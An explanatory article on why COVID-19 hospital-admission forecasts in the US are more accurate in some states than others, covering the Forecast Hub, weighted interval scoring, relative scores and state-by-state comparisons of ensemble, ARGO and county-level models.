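# Why COVID-19 hospitalisation forecasts are more accurate in some US states than in others, and when regional models help

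## What is forecast, by whom, and how forecasts are scored

A COVID-19 hospitalisation forecast estimates how many new patients with confirmed COVID-19 hospitals will admit over the next few weeks, and gives a range of values the true number might take. Research groups in the United States have published such forecasts for individual states since 2020, with an interruption in 2024. The forecasts have been much better for some states than for others. States whose waves rose, peaked or fell at different times from the national wave were particularly hard to forecast, so forecasters have to choose between fitting one model to all the states, fitting a separate model to each state or region, and using an approach in between.

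The forecasts predict hospital admissions, also called incident hospitalisations, which are the number of new patients in a day or a week. This differs from the number of patients in hospital at one time, which also depends on how long people stay. *Behind the Model*, an explainer from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives three reasons for forecasting admissions: hospitals report them widely, they are usually numerous enough to model (deaths are rarer), and a hospital with some warning of a surge can still add staff, buy supplies or postpone elective operations. State forecasts are needed as well as national ones, because a national forecast doesn't help decide where to send staff. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (Wang, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of travel nurses, temporary staff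 for whom demand followed the pandemic's hotspots around the country.

### What a team submits

On 16 October 2026, CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* predicted about 3,600 hospital admissions nationally for the week ending 24 October, with a 95% prediction interval from 2,500 to 5,800. Hospitals had so far reported 3,800 for the week ending 10 October. The central estimate was a small decline from that figure, but the interval also included an increase of about half.

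Each forecast consists of 23 quantiles for each place and week. The 0.9 quantile, for instance, is the number that admissions have a 90% chance of not exceeding, if the forecast is right. The levels are 0.01, 0.025, every step of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95, then 0.975 and 0.99. The 0.5 quantile is the median, and the other 22 form 11 central intervals. For example, the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles bound the 80% interval, and the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles bound the 95% interval. Earlier influenza forecasting contests had asked for probabilities in fixed bins instead. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) explain that bins suited COVID-19 badly because outcomes varied so much between places and months that sensible bins were hard to choose in advance.

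Teams send their quantiles to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a shared public repository with a common file format. Under the rules in force until 2024, forecasts had to be "unconditional". A team could not submit a forecast that assumed, say, that no state would bring in new distancing rules; its quantiles had to be wide enough to allow for all reasonable futures. In practice, most individual models depended on some assumption, explicit or not, about how policy, behaviour and the virus would develop (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*).

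In 2021–22, teams forecast daily hospital admissions. They could forecast up to 130 days ahead, but the standard task covered 28 days, so a full submission for one state held 644 numbers (23 quantiles for each of 28 days). Teams now forecast the weekly total, from Sunday to Saturday. They can submit forecasts for the nation, the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico to CDC's *COVID-19 Forecast Hub*, the current repository, by 11 p.m. Eastern time each Wednesday. Horizon 0 is the week in progress, horizons 1 to 3 are the three weeks after it, and horizon −1 is the week just ended.

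In the October example, forecasts were due on Wednesday 14 October, and the latest data ended on 10 October. Horizon 0 was the week ending 17 October and horizon 1 the week ending 24 October. In the current Hub's numbering, horizon 3 is therefore the week ending 7 November, four weeks after the last reported week. A "three-week" score from the current Hub may not be comparable with a "three-week-ahead" score from an older evaluation, because the two may start counting from different weeks.

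### Who runs the Hub, and the state of hospital reporting

The Reich Laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the Hub with CDC in April 2020. Wang and colleagues counted 17 models in the Hub that forecast admissions during the pandemic. Seven were compartmental models, which simulate people moving between states of health such as susceptible, infected and recovered. Most of the others extrapolated statistically from past data. The original Hub stopped accepting hospitalisation forecasts on 1 May 2024. CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics coordinates the present Hub, to which twelve modelling groups contributed thirteen eligible forecasts of admissions in mid-October 2026.

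Forecasters depend on hospital reports both as input and, later, to score their forecasts. The federal reporting requirement lapsed after 30 April 2024. Officials encouraged hospitals to keep reporting voluntarily, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals push back on new rules to report capacity, COVID data*, but CDC omits the figures from 28 April to 1 November 2024 from its charts. This leaves a six-month gap for any model that needs an unbroken series.

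Mandatory hospital reporting resumed on 1 November 2024. Under *Updates to the Condition of Participation (CoP) Requirements for Hospitals* (2024), a memo from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, hospitals must report weekly to CDC's National Healthcare Safety Network, and those that persistently fail to do so may lose their place in Medicare and Medicaid. Hospitals once had to give daily values for new admissions but may now send one weekly total, so a weekly forecast target is the natural choice.

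Hospital reporting is still incomplete. In August 2026 CDC's *Severe Viral Respiratory Illness* cautioned that delays may affect the latest two weeks of data, and on 16 October CDC listed 31 states, plus Washington DC and Puerto Rico, where fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete figures for the most recent week. Until late reports arrive, a state's latest count is too low, and a model that extrapolates from it can project a decline that isn't real. Evaluators therefore distinguish data vintages, meaning the data as they stood on a given day. A fair test of a model uses the vintage its makers would have had when the forecast was due.

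Much of the evidence on state-level accuracy comes from the Delta and Omicron waves. The Delta wave hit most states in the summer and autumn of 2021. The Omicron wave began in December 2021, peaked in January 2022 and had largely receded by the end of February. Omicron was harder to anticipate because admissions followed the surge in cases by only about 3.6 days on average, according to Wang and colleagues, and because home testing had made case counts unreliable.

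### The baseline and the ensemble

Almost every evaluation uses two reference forecasts. One, the baseline, repeats the latest observed value at every horizon, with an uncertainty band based on the size of past changes. If a state had 90 admissions last week, the baseline's median forecast is 90 for each of the next two weeks. The baseline is hard to beat while admissions are flat, but it lags during any sustained rise or decline.

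The ensemble combines the forecasts of several models. CDC's current version takes the median of the submitted values separately for each location, horizon and quantile level. If five models' 0.9 quantiles for a state are 110, 120, 130, 150 and 400, the ensemble's 0.9 quantile is 130, whereas their average is 182. The Hub first used the average, then switched to the median in late July 2020. It also ran a "trained" ensemble, a weighted median of the ten models with the best scores over the preceding 12 weeks.

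An ensemble does not cancel errors that its members share. If every model assumes the same wrong transmissibility or uses the same incomplete data, the ensemble will be wrong too, and CDC warns that its ensemble may miss rapid changes of trend. The record of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensembles supports this. From the week of 27 September 2021, the official ensemble forecast admissions only 14 days ahead because longer horizons had proved unreliable. The Hub kept producing a 28-day ensemble for research but advised against using it in public health decisions. A study of the Omicron wave that reports beating "the Hub ensemble" at 28 days is therefore comparing its model with a forecast that the Hub itself considered unreliable at that range.

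### Three things called a "national model"

The phrase "national model" covers at least three designs, and they behave very differently in a state that diverges from the country.

One is a pooled model, in which all states share a single set of parameters. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2026), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, list one such model, UMASS-ar6_pooled, among the top individual performers in today's Hub. It is autoregressive, which means that it predicts the next values of a series from that series' own recent values. A toy version shows what sharing does. Let every state follow the rule

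$$\hat{y}_{s,t+1} = y_{s,t} + 0.8\,(y_{s,t} - y_{s,t-1}),$$

where $y_{s,t}$ is the number of admissions in state $s$ in week $t$. The factor 0.8 is the same everywhere. Now take an imaginary country of two states. In North, admissions rose from 100 to 120 last week; in South they fell from 100 to 80. The shared rule forecasts 136 for North and 64 for South. One set of parameters has produced two opposite forecasts, because the rule takes each state's own recent data as its input. What a pooled model imposes on every state is the relation between past and future, here the assumption that four fifths of last week's change will repeat itself. If waves in South regularly turn sooner than that, the rule will overshoot there.

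A model may also be "national" in that its inputs include data from other states or the whole country. One such input is Wang and colleagues' Social Proximity to Hospitalizations, which weights admissions in other states by how closely Facebook friendships connect them to the state being forecast. The choice of inputs is independent of how the parameters are fitted. For example, a separate model whose parameters are estimated only from Ohio's data can still use the national total as an input. Data from elsewhere can improve a forecast when a wave reaches connected states first, but make it worse when the state's admissions are about to diverge from those elsewhere and the model gives the outside data too much weight.

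The remaining design forecasts one national total and divides it among the states, usually by their recent shares. In the two-state country, the total was 200 in both weeks, so a forecaster would reasonably expect 200 again. North's share is now 60% and South's is 40%, which gives forecasts of 120 and 80. These equal the current counts, so they miss both states' trends. With fixed shares, every state's forecast rises and falls at the national rate, so a state whose trend differs from the nation's gets a wrong forecast even when the national one is perfect.

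Much of the criticism of national models applies only to this last design. A pooled model can follow a diverging state once the divergence shows in that state's admissions. Whether it does so as well as a separate or partly pooled model depends on how much data each state has and how much the states differ.

### The weighted interval score

Forecasts with 23 quantiles need a score that takes account of the whole spread as well as the median. The Hub's evaluators use the weighted interval score (WIS), which Bracher and colleagues set out for this purpose. Its building block is the score of a single interval. Let an interval run from $l$ to $u$ with nominal level $1-\alpha$, so that $\alpha = 0.2$ for an 80% interval, and let $y$ be the outcome. Then

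$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u).$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is the width of the interval. The other two are penalties for outcomes below or above it, proportional to the distance of the miss. For $K$ intervals and a median $m$, the WIS is

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

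The Hub uses all 11 intervals, but one is enough to show how the scoring works. Suppose a team forecasts a median of 100 admissions with an 80% interval from 80 to 130, the baseline forecasts a median of 90 with an 80% interval from 60 to 120, and 150 patients are admitted.

| | Team's forecast | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the interval | 50 | 60 |
| Distance of 150 above the interval | 20 | 30 |
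| Penalty (distance × 2/0.2) | 200 | 300 |
| Interval score | 250 | 360 |
| Error of the median | 50 | 60 |
| WIS | (25 + 25) / 1.5 = 33.3 | (30 + 36) / 1.5 = 44.0 |

Multiplying the penalty $\frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)$ by the weight $\frac{\alpha}{2}$ leaves $y-u$, so before the final division, each interval that misses adds one point for every admission between its nearer limit and the observed value, whatever the interval's level. Width adds much less, only a tenth of the width for an 80% interval and a hundredth for a 98% interval. The team's score is the sum of 25 for the median, 5 for width and 20 for the miss, divided by 1.5. Evaluators often publish this split, with the penalties for over- and underprediction listed separately, because it shows whether a poor score came from wide intervals or from narrow ones that missed.

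The weighted interval score (WIS) is measured in admissions, and lower is better. For a forecast that consists of a single number, it equals the absolute error. The score is proper, meaning that forecasters cannot expect to improve it by reporting anything other than their true belief. It takes into account how far the forecast was from the outcome, whereas the logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to the exact outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare a wide forecast with mean 60 and a sharper one with mean 80 when the outcome is 190. The wide forecast has a slightly better logarithmic score, since its heavier tail gives 190 a slightly higher probability. The sharper forecast has the better WIS, at 87.8 against 103.9, because its quantiles are closer to 190. That seems the right ranking for someone counting beds. One drawback is that the WIS penalises a shortfall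 and an excess of the same size equally, although an unexpected surge may do a hospital far more harm than unnecessary preparation.

Evaluators then average the scores over weeks, places and horizons, but *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* stresses that the WIS is strongly correlated with the size of the counts. If every number in the table above were ten times larger, both scores would be too, though neither forecast would be better or worse. For the same reason, scores for weekly totals are larger than scores for daily counts, so results for the 2021–22 target and today's are not on the same scale.

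Aygün and colleagues built ERA, an AI system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites forecasting code and a search procedure chooses which versions to develop further. In a retrospective test on the 2024–25 season, its forecasts had an average WIS of 26 across 52 jurisdictions and four horizons, compared with 29 for the Hub ensemble. ERA used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025, whereas the Hub's teams had only the version available each week. Large states also count more heavily in this average, so a 10% error in California changes it far more than a 10% error in Vermont. The average is therefore a reasonable measure of total error but a poor guide to forecast accuracy in any one small state.

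### Relative WIS

Dividing the team's score by the baseline's removes the effect of scale. In the example, 33.3 / 44.0 = 0.76, so the team's error was 24% lower than the baseline's. The ratio would still be 0.76 if all the admissions were multiplied by ten.

This ratio works when both models have forecast exactly the same things. In the Hub they often have not, because teams join late, skip weeks or leave out states. Suppose the baseline scores 10 in a quiet week and 90 in a surge week. Model A covers both weeks and scores 8 and 60. Model B covers only the quiet week and scores 9. B's average of 9 looks much better than A's average of 34, but only because B's team skipped the surge week.

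The Hub's relative WIS deals with this by comparing models in pairs, each pair only on the forecasts that both made. For models $i$ and $j$ let $r_{ij}$ be the ratio of their average scores on that shared set. With $M$ models in all,

$$\theta_i = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{M} r_{ij}\Big)^{1/M}, \qquad \text{relative WIS}_i = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

The quantity $\theta_i$ is the geometric mean of the model's $M$ ratios (the $M$th root of their product), including its ratio of 1 with itself. In the example, A against the baseline gives 68/100 = 0.68, B against the baseline gives 0.90, and A against B, on the quiet week alone, gives 8/9 = 0.89. The relative WIS is 0.72 for A and 0.85 for B, so A now ranks ahead of B, as it should. A's figure is slightly above 0.68 because its narrower lead over B also counts. When no forecasts are missing, the formula reduces to the ratio of average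 scores.

Cramer and colleagues found a relative WIS of 0.61 for the Hub ensemble's forecasts of weekly deaths in 2020–21, or 39% less error than the baseline. However, not all studies use the same baseline. *EpiFlow* (2026), which uses wastewater signals to forecast disease, uses a fitted time-series model (ARIMA), and *The influence of ensemble size and composition* scales its results to a replica of a Hub ensemble. A value of 0.9 against either of those may be harder to achieve than 0.9 against a forecast that repeats last week's number.

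To compare states, evaluators compute the relative WIS within each state. This removes the effect of population size but makes the score depend on how well the baseline performed there. Where admissions barely moved, the baseline was nearly right, so even an excellent model will score close to 1. A mediocre model can look good in a state with long, steady climbs because the baseline performed poorly. Reading the absolute WIS per capita alongside the relative WIS helps to separate the two cases.

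### Coverage

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated prediction interval. It should match the nominal level, so 80% intervals should contain about 80% of outcomes. In the evaluation by Cramer and colleagues, the ensemble's 95% intervals for deaths covered 90% of outcomes and its 50% intervals covered 53%. Most individual models had coverage below the nominal level, and the worst model's 95% intervals covered 31% of outcomes, a sign of severe overconfidence.

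Forecasters can easily get good coverage by making their intervals uselessly wide, so evaluators report coverage together with the WIS. Coverage is also an average, and averaging over states can hide differences between them. *EpiFlow* computes coverage across locations on a given date, while Cramer and colleagues pool weeks, states and horizons. A pooled figure of 80% could come from 80% coverage in every state, or from 95% in half of them and 65% in the rest.

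Coverage for a single state avoids that problem but rests on few observations. With 50 weekly forecasts and independent errors, a perfectly calibrated 80% interval could by chance cover anywhere from about 69% to 91% of outcomes. The real range is wider because errors within a wave are not independent, and an interval that is too low one week tends to be too low the next.

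## How much accuracy differs between states

In 2021 the Hub ensemble's forecasts of hospital admissions for the coming week missed by an average of 10 patients in Vermont and 949 in Florida, according to the state tables in Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), *COVID-19 Hospitalizations Forecasts Using Internet Search Data*. Florida has more than 30 times as many residents as Vermont, so its errors would have been larger even if the forecasts were equally good. Relative to a simple forecast that repeats last week's total, the ensemble did slightly better in Florida than in Vermont. How much accuracy differs between states, and which states rank worst, therefore depends on how error is measured.

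### Putting large and small states on one scale

Suppose a model forecasts 900 admissions for a large state, where 1,000 patients arrive, and 30 for a small state, where 50 arrive.

| | Large state | Small state |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 900 | 30 |
| Outcome | 1,000 | 50 |
| Error in admissions | 100 | 20 |
| Percentage error | 10% | 40% |
| Error after taking logarithms | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Error after taking square roots | 1.6 | 1.6 |

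The average WIS is measured in admissions, so it makes the large state's forecasts look five times worse. Dividing by population only partly corrects this, because a state with a severe wave has more admissions per resident. Its error per resident will usually be larger even if its forecasts are just as accurate relative to the number of admissions.

Percentage error adjusts for the size of both the wave and the state, but it penalises an overestimate more than an underestimate by the same factor. A forecast of half the actual admissions has an error of 50%, while a forecast of double has an error of 100%. The error of an underestimate can't exceed 100%, however low the forecast. Ranking models by percentage error therefore favours those that forecast low. The measure is also erratic in small states. If a model forecasts four admissions and one patient is admitted, the error is 300%, and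 if nobody is admitted, the error is undefined.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, recommend taking logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before computing the score, as a complement to scoring the raw counts. For a single-number forecast $\hat{y}$ and outcome $y$, the error becomes

$$|\log \hat{y} - \log y| = |\log(\hat{y}/y)|.$$

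Forecasts of half the outcome and double the outcome now both receive a penalty of 0.69. The penalty is close to the symmetric percentage error, which divides the miss by the average of forecast and outcome, unless the forecast is off by more than a factor of two or three. The score also remains proper.

The log error also reflects the error in a model's estimate of epidemic growth. Suppose a state has 100 admissions this week and a model predicts growth at a rate of 0.1 a week for two weeks, while the true rate is 0.3. The forecast is $100e^{0.2} = 122$ and the outcome is $100e^{0.6} = 182$. The log error is 0.4, which is the growth rate error of 0.2 multiplied by two weeks. With the same rates, a state that starts from 1,000 admissions also has a log error of 0.4, but its forecast is 601 patients too low instead of 60. If the model had overestimated the growth rate by 0.2 instead, predicting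 0.5, its forecast for the first state would have been 90 patients too high. The error in raw counts is therefore smaller when a model underestimates growth than when it overestimates it by the same amount.

When Bosse and colleagues rescored forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub on the log scale, the models' rankings changed. The log scale penalised models relatively more for missing the start of an upswing, when counts are still low, and less for missing the downturn after a peak. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* uses the same log-scale WIS for COVID-19 projections in England.

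The log scale can overcorrect in small states. Suppose one state averages 16 admissions a week and another averages 1,600, with only chance variation around those levels. Under the usual (Poisson) model, the variance equals the mean, so the standard deviations are 4 and 40. If both states have perfect forecasts, which give the true probabilities, the approximation that Bosse and colleagues use gives expected scores (lower is better) of about 2.3 for the small state and 23 for the large one on the natural scale. On the log scale, the scores are about 0.14 and 0.014. The small state's forecast therefore looks ten times better than the large state's on the natural scale and ten times worse on the log scale, even though both are perfect.

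Taking square roots would make these two scores equal, which is why the two misses in the table come out the same. Taking logarithms makes them equal when the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean. That is a fair description of large counts, where errors about the growth rate matter more than chance, but a poor one of a state with a handful of admissions a week. Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues first add one to every number to allow for weeks with no admissions. A forecast of 2 when nobody is admitted is then penalised as much as a forecast of 302 when 100 patients are admitted.

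Relative WIS avoids most of this because it compares two forecasts for the same state, but chance limits how low it can go. If a state's expected admissions are steady and the weekly count varies only by chance, a forecast that repeats last week's count is off by the chance variation in both weeks, while the best possible forecast is off only by next week's. The first forecast's error is about $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, so the best possible forecast has a relative score of about 0.71. No model can reliably reach 0.4 in such a state, though a good model can in a state with large, partly predictable waves.

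### Deaths and cases, 2020–21

Cramer and colleagues scored forecasts of weekly deaths, rather than hospital admissions, from 28 models in 55 locations (the 50 states, Washington DC, three territories and the nation) over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The ensemble's relative WIS was 0.4 in New York, New Jersey and Indiana, and 0.5 in California, Massachusetts and the nation as a whole. At the high end, it was 0.9 in Vermont, Guam and the US Virgin Islands.

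The three lowest-ranked places all have small populations, which fits the argument about chance. But population alone doesn't explain the ranking, since Indiana did better than California with about a sixth of its population. These values probably overstate how accurately admissions can be forecast. Deaths follow cases and admissions with a delay, so forecasters can see part of a coming wave of deaths in existing data.

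Cases come earlier than hospitalisations, and forecasts of them were less accurate. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez et al.) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases made between 28 July 2020 and 21 December 2021. About 9.4 million of these were for counties, 280,000 for states and territories, and 5,000 for the nation. Models from eleven teams beat the baseline nationally, but only seven did at state level.

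Relative to the baseline, most teams did better for the nation than for states, and better for populous counties than for small ones. Lopez and colleagues attribute this to chance, which matters more where counts are small. But three teams did better in smaller places, and the Hub ensemble's relative WIS was much the same at every scale. Forecasts of some other infectious diseases have been more skilful at smaller scales, probably because local transmission predicts local cases better than it predicts a total over many places.

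For case forecasts, the baseline was hard to beat in Colorado and Kansas and easier to beat in Mississippi, South Carolina and West Virginia. Population cannot explain these differences either, since West Virginia has less than a third of Colorado's residents. Accuracy varied more between teams than between places, so a state official could lose more accuracy by choosing a poor model than by working in a difficult state.

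### Hospital admissions in 2021

The most detailed state results for admissions come from the study by Wang, Ma and colleagues, who tested ARGO (AutoRegression with GOogle search data). ARGO fits a separate model for each state, using the state's admissions over the last seven days, its confirmed cases and vaccination rate, the day of the week, admissions in neighbouring states, and the national frequency of 11 Google searches such as "loss of taste". National search data are less noisy than a small state's.

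Every Monday ARGO refits its coefficients on the preceding 56 days. Each day gets 0.8 times the weight of the day after it, so a week-old observation counts about a fifth as much as the newest. A penalty on the size of the coefficients reduces them to zero for unhelpful inputs. In the journal version of the study, the researchers removed one kind of input at a time, and the errors were relatively high without the search data.

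The study tested forecasts made one and two weeks ahead for the 50 states and Washington DC, from 4 January to 27 December 2021. It compared ARGO with the Hub ensemble, the Hub baseline, three individual Hub models and two simple models: a naive model that repeats the last week's total, and AR7, an autoregression on the last seven days. All the scores are for single-number forecasts, so they don't measure whether the forecast intervals were the right width.

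The ensemble's one-week-ahead errors show how much the choice of measure matters. The first column of figures below is the average error in weekly admissions. The other three divide that error by the state's 2020 census population, by the naive model's error and by the Hub baseline's error.

| State | Average error | Per 100,000 residents | Relative to naive model | Relative to Hub baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
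| Florida | 949 | 4.4 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Vermont | 10 | 1.6 | 1.08 | 0.63 |
| Kentucky | 232 | 5.1 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Washington | 72 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Mississippi | 125 | 4.2 | 1.30 | 1.16 |
| Massachusetts | 74 | 1.1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Alabama | 253 | 5.0 | 1.21 | 1.27 |
| Rhode Island | 19 | 1.7 | 0.96 | 0.39 |

Each column has a different worst state, both among these eight places and among all 51. Florida has the largest error in admissions, Kentucky the largest per resident, Mississippi the largest relative to the naive model and Alabama the largest relative to the Hub baseline. The places with the smallest errors on the same four measures are, in order, Vermont, Washington, Massachusetts and Rhode Island. The largest error in admissions is about 90 times the smallest. This ratio falls to between five and six after adjusting for population, and to less than two when errors are measured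 relative to the naive model.

The last two columns differ even though both reference forecasts assume no change. The naive model repeats a whole week's total, whereas the Hub baseline repeated the latest day's count for every future day. Daily counts are noisy in small states, and one faulty report can make the whole week's forecast badly wrong. In Maine, the average error was 57 admissions for the baseline, 19 for the naive model and 23 for the ensemble. The ensemble's error was therefore much lower than the baseline's (a ratio of 0.41) but higher than the naive model's (1.22).

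Maine's baseline also had a root mean squared error of 172, against 27 for the naive model. This measure is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large misses more weight. The baseline's figure was three times its average error, which suggests a few very large misses. A claim that a model "beat the baseline by 60%" in a small state is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the baseline used a day or a week of data. The current Hub's weekly target removes this problem.

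In one-week-ahead forecasts, the ensemble had lower errors than the Hub baseline in 47 of the 51 places, but higher errors than the naive model in 21. The comparison with the naive model slightly favours that model, because the researchers ran it afterwards, while the Hub's teams forecast in real time.

Two weeks ahead, the ensemble did worse than the naive model in only eight states: Alabama, Iowa, Maine, Mississippi, New Hampshire, South Dakota, Utah and Wyoming. One week ahead, it had also done worse in all eight. The ratio of its two-week error to the naive model's ranged from 0.72 in Massachusetts to 1.16 in South Dakota. Modelling the trend therefore helped more at two weeks than at one, as one would expect, since the naive forecast becomes more out of date over time.

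ARGO's advantage depended much more on a state's size. Its error one week ahead was a median of 37% lower than the naive model's in the ten most populous states and 11% lower in the ten least populous places. In Vermont and Wyoming, its error was higher than the naive model's. ARGO did best in Florida, where its error was 0.37 times the naive model's, although the ensemble's error was larger there than in any other state. The ensemble was hardly more accurate than the naive model in Florida, Texas or California. Hospitalisations in those states could therefore be forecast a week ahead, at least in hindsight, and the ensemble missed much of the predictable change.

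Mississippi is a similar case. The ensemble's average error there was 125 admissions, compared with 96 for the naive model. Judged by the ensemble alone, Mississippi would be the hardest state in the country relative to the naive model. But AR7, a plain autoregression that used only the state's own recent admissions, had an error of 73, about a quarter lower than the naive model's, and ARGO had an error of 69. A state's score depends on both the state and the model, so it takes several models to tell whether a state is hard to forecast or a particular model suits it badly.

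Averaged over all places, ARGO's forecasts were off by 115 admissions one week ahead and the ensemble's by 162. Part of that lead probably comes from the researchers running ARGO in hindsight. They also ran AR7 in hindsight, and it beat the ensemble at one week with an error of 134, even though it uses no search data or data from neighbouring states. AR7 is therefore the fairer comparison for ARGO, whose errors were 14% lower than AR7's at one week and 12% lower at two. At two weeks, the ensemble's error (265) was lower than AR7's (276) and much closer to ARGO's (244).

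### Differences within California

A state's average accuracy can hide large differences between its counties. *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts* (White, McCorvie and colleagues, 2023) evaluated forecasts for 55 of California's 58 counties from February 2021 to February 2022. The forecasts predicted the hospital census, the number of patients in hospital on a given day, which usually changes more smoothly than admissions. The study compared four individual models, the state's ensemble and a baseline that repeats the previous week's average.

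To compare counties, they divided the average error by the county's usual hospital capacity. An error of 5 then means the forecast missed by 5% of capacity, which is more useful to a hospital planner than an error per resident. On this scale, the ensemble's errors were larger and more variable in less populous counties. Chance is one likely reason. Another is that fewer models covered those counties, so the ensemble combined fewer forecasts. COVID NearTerm, the best model in head-to-head comparisons, provided no forecasts for the rural counties of northern California.

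Relative scores were difficult to use in small counties because some models had an average error of exactly zero there, which makes the ratio of two models' errors either zero or infinite. White and colleagues therefore left seven counties with 25 or fewer units of hospital capacity out of the head-to-head comparison. The same problem may arise when evaluating forecasts for small states over short periods.

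The best model changed from county to county and from wave to wave. In San Diego County, LEMMA, a compartmental model, made the best two-week-ahead forecasts during the Alpha wave, while COVID NearTerm, an autoregressive model, was best most often during Delta and Omicron. In Trinity County, one of the least populous, a simple growth model was best on most dates during Alpha and Omicron, and a model from Columbia University was best during Delta. Columbia's model ranked last overall but did better than average in two counties, Plumas and Inyo.

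White and colleagues then tested whether features of a county could predict which model would win. They used a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees. It named the winner correctly 61% of the time for forecasts 7 days ahead, 66% for 14 days and 68% for 21 days. The most informative features were:

- vaccination coverage in the county
- the effective reproduction number (how many people each infected person goes on to infect) and its change over the past week
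- the county's population
- the share of each variant in the region.

Income, poverty, unemployment and education mattered less.

This suggests that the stage of the epidemic is a better guide to the choice of model than a county's social make-up. But vaccination coverage rose through the year and variants replaced one another in a fixed order, so both features partly indicate the date. The algorithm may have learned which model did well in August 2021, which would be little help in a later wave. Forecasts from neighbouring days are also similar, so the accuracy figures are too high if days from the same week were in both the training and the test data. A stricter test would be to train the algorithm on the Alpha and Delta waves and have it predict which models forecast best during Omicron.

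### Whether the same states stay difficult

Some states rank near the top or bottom across targets and periods, as they would if difficulty were a fixed property of a state. Massachusetts and Indiana were among the ensemble's best states for deaths in 2020–21 and, relative to the naive model, for admissions in 2021. Vermont was near the bottom for deaths, and the ensemble failed to beat the naive model there for admissions at either horizon.

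In other states, relative accuracy changed a lot from one target to another. California was among the better states for deaths, with a relative WIS of 0.5, but the ensemble did slightly worse than the naive model for its admissions one week ahead. Models readily beat the baseline for cases in Mississippi, yet for admissions it was the ensemble's worst state relative to the naive model. These comparisons are loose because the targets, dates and reference forecasts all differ, but they are enough to rule out a single list of hard-to-forecast states that holds for every purpose.

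In Lopez and colleagues' evaluation of case forecasts, scores varied more from week to week than between teams or jurisdictions. Nearly every model had high errors in December 2020 and January 2021 and low errors in June 2021. Forecasting becomes difficult in almost every state at once when a new variant takes over. The last ensemble forecasts of cases that CDC published, in December 2021, had the worst scores of the whole period, and in most locations the reported number fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

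The timing of a wave can change a state's rank. In 2021, the ensemble's admissions forecasts had similar average errors in Georgia (446) and New York (396), but the root mean squared error was much larger in New York (832) than in Georgia (668). Georgia was harder to forecast in a typical week, while New York's errors were concentrated in fewer, worse weeks. Averaging over a quiet spring and a severe winter overstates the spring errors and understates the winter ones.

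Interval coverage is unstable in the same way. Cramer and colleagues examined death forecasts in selected states during four waves. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes in the waves they chose for North Dakota and Florida. They contained at least 95% in the waves chosen for Louisiana and Michigan, but only because the intervals were very wide. In all four states, the median forecast was too low while deaths rose and too high while they fell.

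This evidence suggests that places with few admissions have a fairly lasting disadvantage in relative scores, because chance limits how much any model can improve. Most of the remaining difficulty seems to change as waves come and go. The state-level evidence is more limited for admissions than for deaths and cases, since the ARGO study covers one year and ends just as Omicron arrives. A fair comparison of two states needs at least to use the same weeks for both and report growth, peak and decline separately, so that a state doesn't score worse just because its wave fell inside the test period.

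### Whether any model leads everywhere

For deaths, the Hub ensemble was the only one of 28 models to beat the baseline in all 55 locations, and it ranked in the top half for more than three quarters of the outcomes it forecast. Yet it made the single best forecast less often than any other model. Every model, including those with poor averages, was best somewhere at some time. The ensemble's results are as one would expect of a median, which avoids most extreme forecasts that turn out to be wrong but rarely matches an extreme forecast that turns out to be right.

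Only the ensemble and a model called LNQ-ens1 forecast cases at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory. LNQ-ens1 scored better overall than the ensemble, but its team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Relative WIS only partly corrects for the advantage of missing the later surges.

ARGO had a large average lead in forecasting 2021 admissions, but while it had the lowest average error in 43 of 51 places one week ahead, it did so in only 29 two weeks ahead. The ensemble was outright best in 15 of the other 22, including Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Massachusetts. In Maine, South Dakota and Wyoming, no model did better than repeating last week's total.

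In California, COVID NearTerm and LEMMA beat the ensemble overall, though not in every county, when White and colleagues compared each pair of models only on the forecasts both had made. They suggest weighting the models by their past performance in each place. This is attractive but risky, because in their own results, weights learned in San Diego during the Alpha wave would have favoured LEMMA just before COVID NearTerm overtook it.

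The most recent comparison is for influenza, not COVID-19. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) scored forecasts of weekly influenza admissions for the nation, the 50 states and Washington DC from 22 November 2025 to 20 May 2026. Of the 53 models submitted, 39 covered at least three quarters of the required forecasts. Twelve of these consistently beat the baseline in all jurisdictions, a much larger share than the one in 28 for COVID-19 deaths. The ensemble was among the twelve but ranked only seventh overall. Google's model ranked first (Shamsi, 2026, *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*).

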